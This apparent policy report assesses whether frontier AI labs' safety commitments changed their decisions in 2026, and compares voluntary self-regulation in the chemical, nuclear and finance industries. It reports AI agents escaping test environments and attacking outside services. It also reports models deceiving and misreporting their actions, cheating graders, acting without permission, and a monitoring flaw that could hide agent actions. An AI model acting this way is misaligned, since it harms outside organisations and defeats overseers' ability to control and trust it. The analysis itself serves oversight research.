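Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services it does not name. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

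OpenAI had the highest score for documented compliance with the 2023 White House commitments but still had a serious failure. This doesn't show that the commitments were useless, because the score was more than a year old and none of the eight commitments was mainly about containing a model during tests. A company that runs many capable agents also has more chances to lose control of them.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had protected their products better than some of their tests. OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which a model could use tools, and it believes the safeguards on its products would have prevented the attack. Anthropic's security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. OpenAI also conceded in its incident report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

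### What developers gave up

The table lists the main cases from 2026 in which a developer bore a cost, with a government order at the end for contrast.

| Decision | Earlier commitment | Trigger | Action | Length | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays and limits GPT-6 Astra | Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards at its Critical level | Internal tests in early August | Delayed parts of development and release; limited advanced hacking functions to testers | Delay of up to 27 days; no end date for the limits | Hugging Face incident, government pressure, fear of liability |
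| OpenAI's first training pause | Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI now considers too narrow | Hugging Face incident and early results on Astra | Paused some training and held back its largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run restarted on 28 August | Need to repair security, lawsuits |
| OpenAI's second training pause | Monitoring rules published on 18 August | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | Paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Earlier incidents, lawsuits |
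| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | August promise to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour | Internal tests found more deception and unauthorised actions | Cancelled the October release | Still held back on 18 November | Product quality, lawsuits, a Senate hearing |
| Anthropic repairs its training and security | General goals for alignment and security | Signs of cheating in training; growing security risks | Discarded some training, froze changes to training tasks and reassigned engineers | Three days of training lost; a freeze of about a month | Product quality, protection of trade secrets |
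| Anthropic pauses evaluations and training | General goals for alignment and security | Incidents disclosed on 30 July and 4 August | Paused outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | Several weeks for training; some still paused on 31 August | The incidents themselves, a coming share sale |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety framework with conditions for halting a release | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg | Delayed the launch | Unclear | Product quality, opposition to a joint slowdown |
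| Contrast: Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 | None involved | US export-control order in June | Suspended the model | About two and a half weeks | The order explains the suspension |

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because a government order left it no choice. The suspension is evidence of what such an order can do, and it lasted longer than OpenAI's September pause.

Meta's case is much harder to assess. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in September while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The example helped his argument by suggesting that companies already hold models back when they need to, but it doesn't establish that Meta's safety framework required the delay.

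### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that a commitment has mattered. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

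On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model for risky actions in training and testing.

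OpenAI made its final assessment 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts also examined how Astra performed against a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said that only a small group of testers would initially have the advanced hacking functions. Two days later OpenAI released Astra, first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

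The sequence fits the framework well. OpenAI had defined the threshold in advance, a private test result triggered the response, and the company strengthened safeguards during development and before release, as the framework calls for. Government pressure seems a weaker explanation, since a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, although a company can volunteer because it expects an order if it doesn't.

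The Hugging Face incident is a stronger rival explanation. Astra was not involved, but the incident had happened less than a month earlier, and another break-in by an even more capable model would have been disastrous for OpenAI. Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that a company may restrict hacking functions without a written threshold. Its policy has no threshold for hacking, yet it offers partners Claude Mythos 5, which runs without its usual cyber safeguards, but gives ordinary customers protected models. The framework probably influenced when OpenAI acted and what it announced more than whether it restricted access.

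It is also uncertain how much the delay hurt OpenAI, because the company had not announced a release date and outsiders can't tell when Astra would otherwise have come out. The 7 August decision can't have delayed the start of release by more than 27 days. The restrictions may have hurt OpenAI more than the delay did, because they kept some paying customers from the advanced functions and OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt legitimate work too. OpenAI itself decided when those safeguards were good enough.

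### The two training pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

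OpenAI's safety framework is a weak explanation for this pause. The company said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. Even without a safety commitment, a company whose agents have escaped from a test has to repair the test environment, if only to protect its own systems.

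The September pause is more informative because OpenAI had published relevant rules a month earlier. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were supposed to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, where it accessed a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's stopping rule applies only to the most serious alerts. If this was one of them, OpenAI met its target for raising the alarm but missed its target for stopping the run by about two hours.

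OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began about five days before the company told the public. The trigger was much less serious than the July attack, and a company concerned only with appearances could have stopped one run, fixed the error and said nothing. But OpenAI had reasons besides its own rules to be careful. Regulators and courts were already examining its earlier incidents, and a leak would have made a concealed escape look much worse.

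OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its research systems. Some agents escaped their test environments, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. The company fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that one of the flaws they had found earlier in the year in OpenAI's monitoring could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

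### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unpublished standard

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or misreported its actions, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

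Product quality could also explain the decision, since customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. But the model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, which customers would value. Jain described safety and alignment work as involving trade-offs. A company that cared only about performance might have accepted some misreporting in return for more finished work.

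OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to wait. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI that week. Releasing a less honest model then would have been risky. But Anthropic launched a competing model on the same day as the announcement, which increased the commercial pressure not to wait.

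The link to a specific commitment is weak because OpenAI had not published the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. In August it had said only that it would require "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training. It is therefore unclear whether the model missed a limit set in advance or whether executives looked at mixed results and decided against the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later attributed the decision to the company's safety standards, but it came out two days after California sued OpenAI over its public claims about testing, when the company had a strong reason to present its decisions as the product of firm rules.

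### Anthropic's public and private pauses

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, all during tests run in an outside organisation's environment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed by publication. Outside testers must now follow stricter rules, such as isolating the model by default, stating what it may attack and watching it in real time. Anthropic had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of it was still on hold.

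When Anthropic halted outside evaluations, it suspended a practice that its *Voluntary commitments* lists among its safety work. Someone scoring commitments with a checklist might have marked the company down for this, although continuing an unsafe test would have been worse.

The timing of Anthropic's announcement is harder to defend. On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed its own training pause, which had lasted several weeks, and said most of the work had resumed. The pause had therefore probably begun before Axios published its report. The two companies' pauses may have differed in scope, but readers could not have known that Anthropic was also holding back training.

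Anthropic's earlier decisions are in some ways better evidence, because no public incident forced them. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool the systems that graded it. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as rewarding cheating, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after repairs.

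That same month Anthropic began a company-wide security effort. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

These decisions also have commercial explanations. A model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product, and better security protects trade secrets. In its account, Anthropic gives technical reasons for the decisions and doesn't say that a particular commitment required them. But the security effort fits Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets public goals for security and alignment and says that many of them will need company-wide work. Anthropic described these decisions only after its July incidents, when it wanted to show that it had been careful.

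### Changed decisions and reduced harm

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases show that a decision changed, which is the third level of evidence. Meta's does too, if Zuckerberg's account is accurate. Only Astra's delay has a fairly strong link to a specific threshold the company had written down beforehand. None of the cases shows that harm or risk fell, which is the fourth level, although a few results point in that direction.

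OpenAI tested whether its models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. With the usual production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59%. OpenAI ran these tests itself. According to Mint, however, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that in simulations Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on.

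Detection seems to have become faster. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, about a week after the attack. The September alert took 15 minutes. Two incidents of such different size are too few to establish a trend. Faster detection would, however, limit the damage an escaped agent could do.

In the closest thing to an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that training on such tasks can make a model more dangerous, and it makes the April freeze look sensible. But Anthropic concentrated the bad tasks on purpose,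 so the result can't show how its ordinary models, which still got into real systems, would have behaved without the freeze.

### Records that would make attribution easier

A company could make its decisions much easier to judge by writing down, before a test, which result would stop a release. Suppose OpenAI had given a regulator a dated document promising not to release GPT-6.1 if it misreported its actions in more than 2% of tests. If the model then misreported its actions in 5% of tests, releasing it would clearly break the promise, and cancelling the release would be good evidence that the promise had affected the decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. These documents could include such a limit, provided someone outside the company held a copy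 from before the test.

Researchers do not yet have a good comparison group of non-signatories, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all signed the main pledges and DeepSeek has made similar promises in China. They would also need to know how each developer responded to comparable test results, but a company that publishes few results can delay a model without anyone finding out.

Internal records would probably be the most useful evidence, especially if they covered launches that went ahead. Suppose a company reviewed 40 models, found serious problems in ten and changed its plans for six. It would want to publicise those six, but the other four matter just as much for judging whether its commitments work. The records would have to include the planned launch date, the test results, the final decision and the reasons staff gave at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes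 an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, so OpenAI could start by publishing how often this has happened.

Some outsiders may be able to see such records without waiting for companies to publish them. California could seek OpenAI's records through its lawsuit. METR's staff at Anthropic could ask which launches reviewers had objected to and what happened next.

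## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Frontier AI is too new for anyone to know whether companies that made safety commitments have done less harm than others. Other industries have had voluntary programmes for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Many of the best studies are about pollution in the United States, where larger factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they belong to a programme.

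### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public tended to blame the whole industry for such accidents, and the share of people with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association required all members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

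The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff but let them decide what results to aim for. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose the amount, and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. After ten years, the association had never expelled a member for ignoring the codes, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers that set their own capability thresholds and judge their own progress have similar freedom.

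Five studies cover most of the programme's first two decades, all comparing members with other US chemical companies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) and *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) measured pollution in the years before members needed outside certification. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) measured accidents over roughly the same years. Certification became compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied its effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied its effect on accidents.

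| Study | Plants | Years | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Emissions improved no faster than at other companies, and possibly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Pollution 15.9% higher than at equivalent plants |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | 0.66 or 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method |
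| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | No detectable effect of certification on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | No detectable effect of certification on accidents |

King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members improved faster than they had previously. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so the total alone would have suggested that the programme was working.

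Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. Companies with poor records may have had the most to gain from the programme's good reputation. After allowing for these differences, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. When they compared each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

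That second test was weak because most members had joined at the start, so it relied on the few that joined later or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger handled selection by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with a particular plant. In an earlier draft, they use Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might give Dow a reason to join Responsible Care, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. Researchers can then compare the Louisiana plant with similar plants whose owners felt no such pressure. Using this method, they found that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel three to four years of the industry's average progress.

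This method assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana only through Responsible Care. If Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, Louisiana's pollution would rise even if the programme had no effect. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, mostly found no difference between members and non-members. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

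Accidents are the exception to these poor results. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, members had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year. When they instead used regulatory pressure over pollution to predict which companies would join, they estimated a reduction of 2.99, or 69%. That pressure may have led companies to run their plants more safely in other ways, in which case the larger figure overstates Responsible Care's effect. Even the smaller reduction implied savings of $180 million a year.

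The programme may have prevented accidents but not pollution because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If the same is true of AI, voluntary programmes will probably do more to prevent the theft of a company's models than to prevent those models from attacking other organisations.

Many critics had wanted outside certification, but it seems to have changed little. Auditors certified management systems, so a plant could pass without cutting its emissions. Vidovic and colleagues and Li and colleagues checked whether members' plants improved more than other chemical plants after 2005, so that the effects of a recession or new law on both groups would largely cancel out. Both teams also tried to correct for companies choosing to join. They could have missed a small effect, particularly on accidents,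 which are rare. Some companies may also have prepared for certification before 2005, which would make the change in that year look smaller.

### ISO 14001

Results for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, are more encouraging. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it requires procedures and audits but doesn't limit the harm a certified organisation may cause. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Regulation* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared how long about 150 certified plants and more than 3,500 uncertified ones in the United States spent in breach of clean-air rules during 2000 and 2001.

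The average plant was in breach for 11.4% of that time, or nearly three months. Certification reduced this by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or almost two months. Plants that regulators inspected often, and those that had been in breach about half the time in the past, were more likely to get certified.

The main doubt is whether the plants that chose certification were better run and would have complied better anyway. Potoski and Prakash corrected for this partly by using plants' earlier emissions, which helped predict which plants would join. They assumed that these emissions had no other effect on compliance, because US rules mostly specified equipment and procedures rather than amounts of pollution. This assumption is plausible but hard to verify. Prakash and Potoski concluded in their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average.

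The law already specified what counted as a breach, which may have mattered. An auditor could point out that a plant was breaking a rule, and its managers knew a regulator might find the same problem. An AI company's auditor often has only the company's own framework to judge it against.

### When companies police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that look for and report their own violations. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants that committed to this self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards. Regulators also scrutinised them less. But only plants that already had clean records showed evidence of improvement.

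Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when promises to self-regulate led to real changes at plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because some only wanted to placate the regulator. Plants with poor records were also less likely to follow through. Regulators didn't choose at random which plants to watch, so the closely watched ones may have differed in other ways.

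These findings suggest that governments should be careful about rewarding a pledge with lighter supervision, because an AI company that has had several serious incidents may be the most eager to make a public pledge and the least likely to keep it.

### Results across many programmes

Studies that combine several programmes are mostly discouraging. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined data on more than 30,000 firms and found that companies outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7% better than participants. How the programmes monitored their members also appeared to matter. A few programmes can work well even when the average across different programmes is poor.

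The evidence on products certified as environmentally friendly is mixed. Resources for the Future's *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* cites 14 studies, six of which found environmental or social benefits. One problem is that the producers who join often already meet the standard.

A programme's reputation can also lead officials to overrate its members. The EPA praised members of its Performance Track programme as top performers. But The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* describes a comparison in which members were no more responsible than similar plants outside the programme.

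Most researchers have studied one voluntary programme at a time, according to *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024). Such studies can show whether a programme's members improved, but not whether different rules would have worked better. The paper combines 103 studies of 23 programmes to compare how rigorously each was run.

### Nuclear power's peer inspections

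US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives of other utilities learn which ones are doing badly, and the industry's insurer charges weaker plants more.

If an accident at one nuclear plant causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law requires every reactor operator to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. A serious accident could also turn the public against nuclear power in general.

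INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO and the NRC could each do. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the board of the plant's owner that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left.

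US reactors became much more reliable between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, as unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor a year to fewer than one. Rees credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But the NRC had also tightened its rules, and utilities had a strong commercial reason to keep their reactors running. Nearly every utility joined INPO at once, so there is no good comparison group.

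INPO's inspections can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had developed over several years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

### The brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Hassabis's proposed AI standards body, has much stronger formal powers than INPO. It examines, fines and expels brokerage firms, and bars individual brokers from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of its rules and can overturn its punishments.

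FINRA's public records make its results easier to study than INPO's. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records and found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did were back in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. There might have been much more misconduct without FINRA, but the study couldn't measure that because there was no comparable group of unregulated brokers.

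FINRA and its predecessor also failed to stop two huge frauds. Examiners regularly visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but didn't uncover the fraud in his investment business, over which they had limited authority. They received several warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion. The SEC received its own warnings about both men and failed to act in time. A regulator that oversees an industry body is therefore less useful if it makes the same mistakes.

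### How far frontier AI meets the conditions for success

King and Lenox found that Responsible Care had not made members improve faster, and suggested that effective self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, by one of the same researchers, adds impartial evaluation and a forum for updating the rules. The nuclear case suggests that self-regulation also depends on one company's accident being expensive for the others.

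| Condition | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | FINRA | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Not required | Teams from INPO and other utilities | FINRA's examiners | Broad at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI, not yet compulsory in the US |
| Penalties | Threat of expulsion, never used | Pressure from other executives, higher insurance costs | Fines, bans and expulsion | None under the White House Accord; fines under some laws |
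| Regulator ready to act | No regulator enforced the codes | NRC | SEC | European Commission; no equivalent US federal agency |
| Shared damage | Reputation | Reputation and accident costs | Some loss of investors' trust | Reputation and the threat of stricter laws |

Outside inspection seems to help most when inspectors examine the hazard itself. Independent engineers in Gujarat's auditor trial measured the smoke again, and INPO's teams watch operators at work. But Responsible Care's certifiers mainly looked at management systems. By this standard, METR's attacks on developers' monitoring systems are a better model for AI than certifying that a company has the right procedures.

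AI companies would find it difficult to copy INPO's peer inspections. Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so one gained little by learning another's secrets. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn things very valuable to OpenAI. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but there are very few.

Expulsion is also a weaker threat in an industry with few firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without harming itself. If an AI body with six members expelled one, it could lose a sixth of its funding and much of its influence. Higher insurance costs or the loss of government contracts would be more credible penalties, because neither requires the other members to expel a rival.

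Having few firms does make it easier for each to see what the others are doing, and a large developer may benefit enough from the industry's reputation to pay for precautions even if some rivals don't. But voluntary effort by most companies may still depend on someone forcing the rest to take part, as the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* suggested about Responsible Care. No AI industry body can force an unwilling developer to take part.

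The NRC could act on INPO's warnings because it had its own inspectors at every plant and the power to close one. The European Commission is the closest equivalent for AI, but it has only just begun to use its powers. If an auditor found a dangerous flaw at a US developer, no federal agency would have clear authority to act on the warning.

Shared damage gives companies a reason to cooperate, but not necessarily to reduce harm. According to Jennifer Nash, who has studied environmental codes, trade associations have tended to impose them where the public saw the industry as unsafe or untrustworthy. King and Lenox pointed out that such an association can also protect its members by improving the industry's image without fixing the underlying problem. Nuclear utilities have less room to do this because an accident would cost them money whatever their image. AI developers have no similar arrangement.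 A law that made them all pay after a catastrophe would give each a stronger reason to care about the others' precautions, although a careless developer might behave worse if it expected its rivals to pay.

International rivals weaken all four conditions, because a US body can't inspect or punish a developer in China, and an accident there could still damage American companies. Nuclear operators faced a similar problem after Chernobyl. In 1989 they founded a worldwide association that included Soviet operators and now arranges peer reviews across borders, but Soviet and American operators, unlike rival AI developers, weren't competing for the same customers.

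AI also changes much faster than a nuclear plant, which can run for decades with largely the same equipment. If INPO's inspectors came to an AI company every two years, several newer models would probably have replaced the one they examined last time. They could more usefully re-examine the company's practices, such as how it isolates its tests, restricts access to model weights and responds to alarms.

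The lack of an agreed measure of harm is a serious problem, but researchers studying the chemical industry managed without a perfect one. King and Lenox had to combine emissions of 246 chemicals, and experts disagreed about how toxic each was. Their scale had a correlation of only 0.43 with another EPA scale and 0.13 with one from Purdue University (1 would mean perfect agreement), but using the Purdue scale didn't change their findings.

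An AI version could start by counting the times a model gained unauthorised access to an outside system, weighting each incident by the damage done and how long the company took to notice. The count would leave out many dangers, including biological weapons. It would have to be adjusted for how many agents each company runs, as King and Lenox adjusted for the size of each plant. Every developer, including those that have signed no pledge, would need to follow the same monitoring rules for the counts to be comparable.
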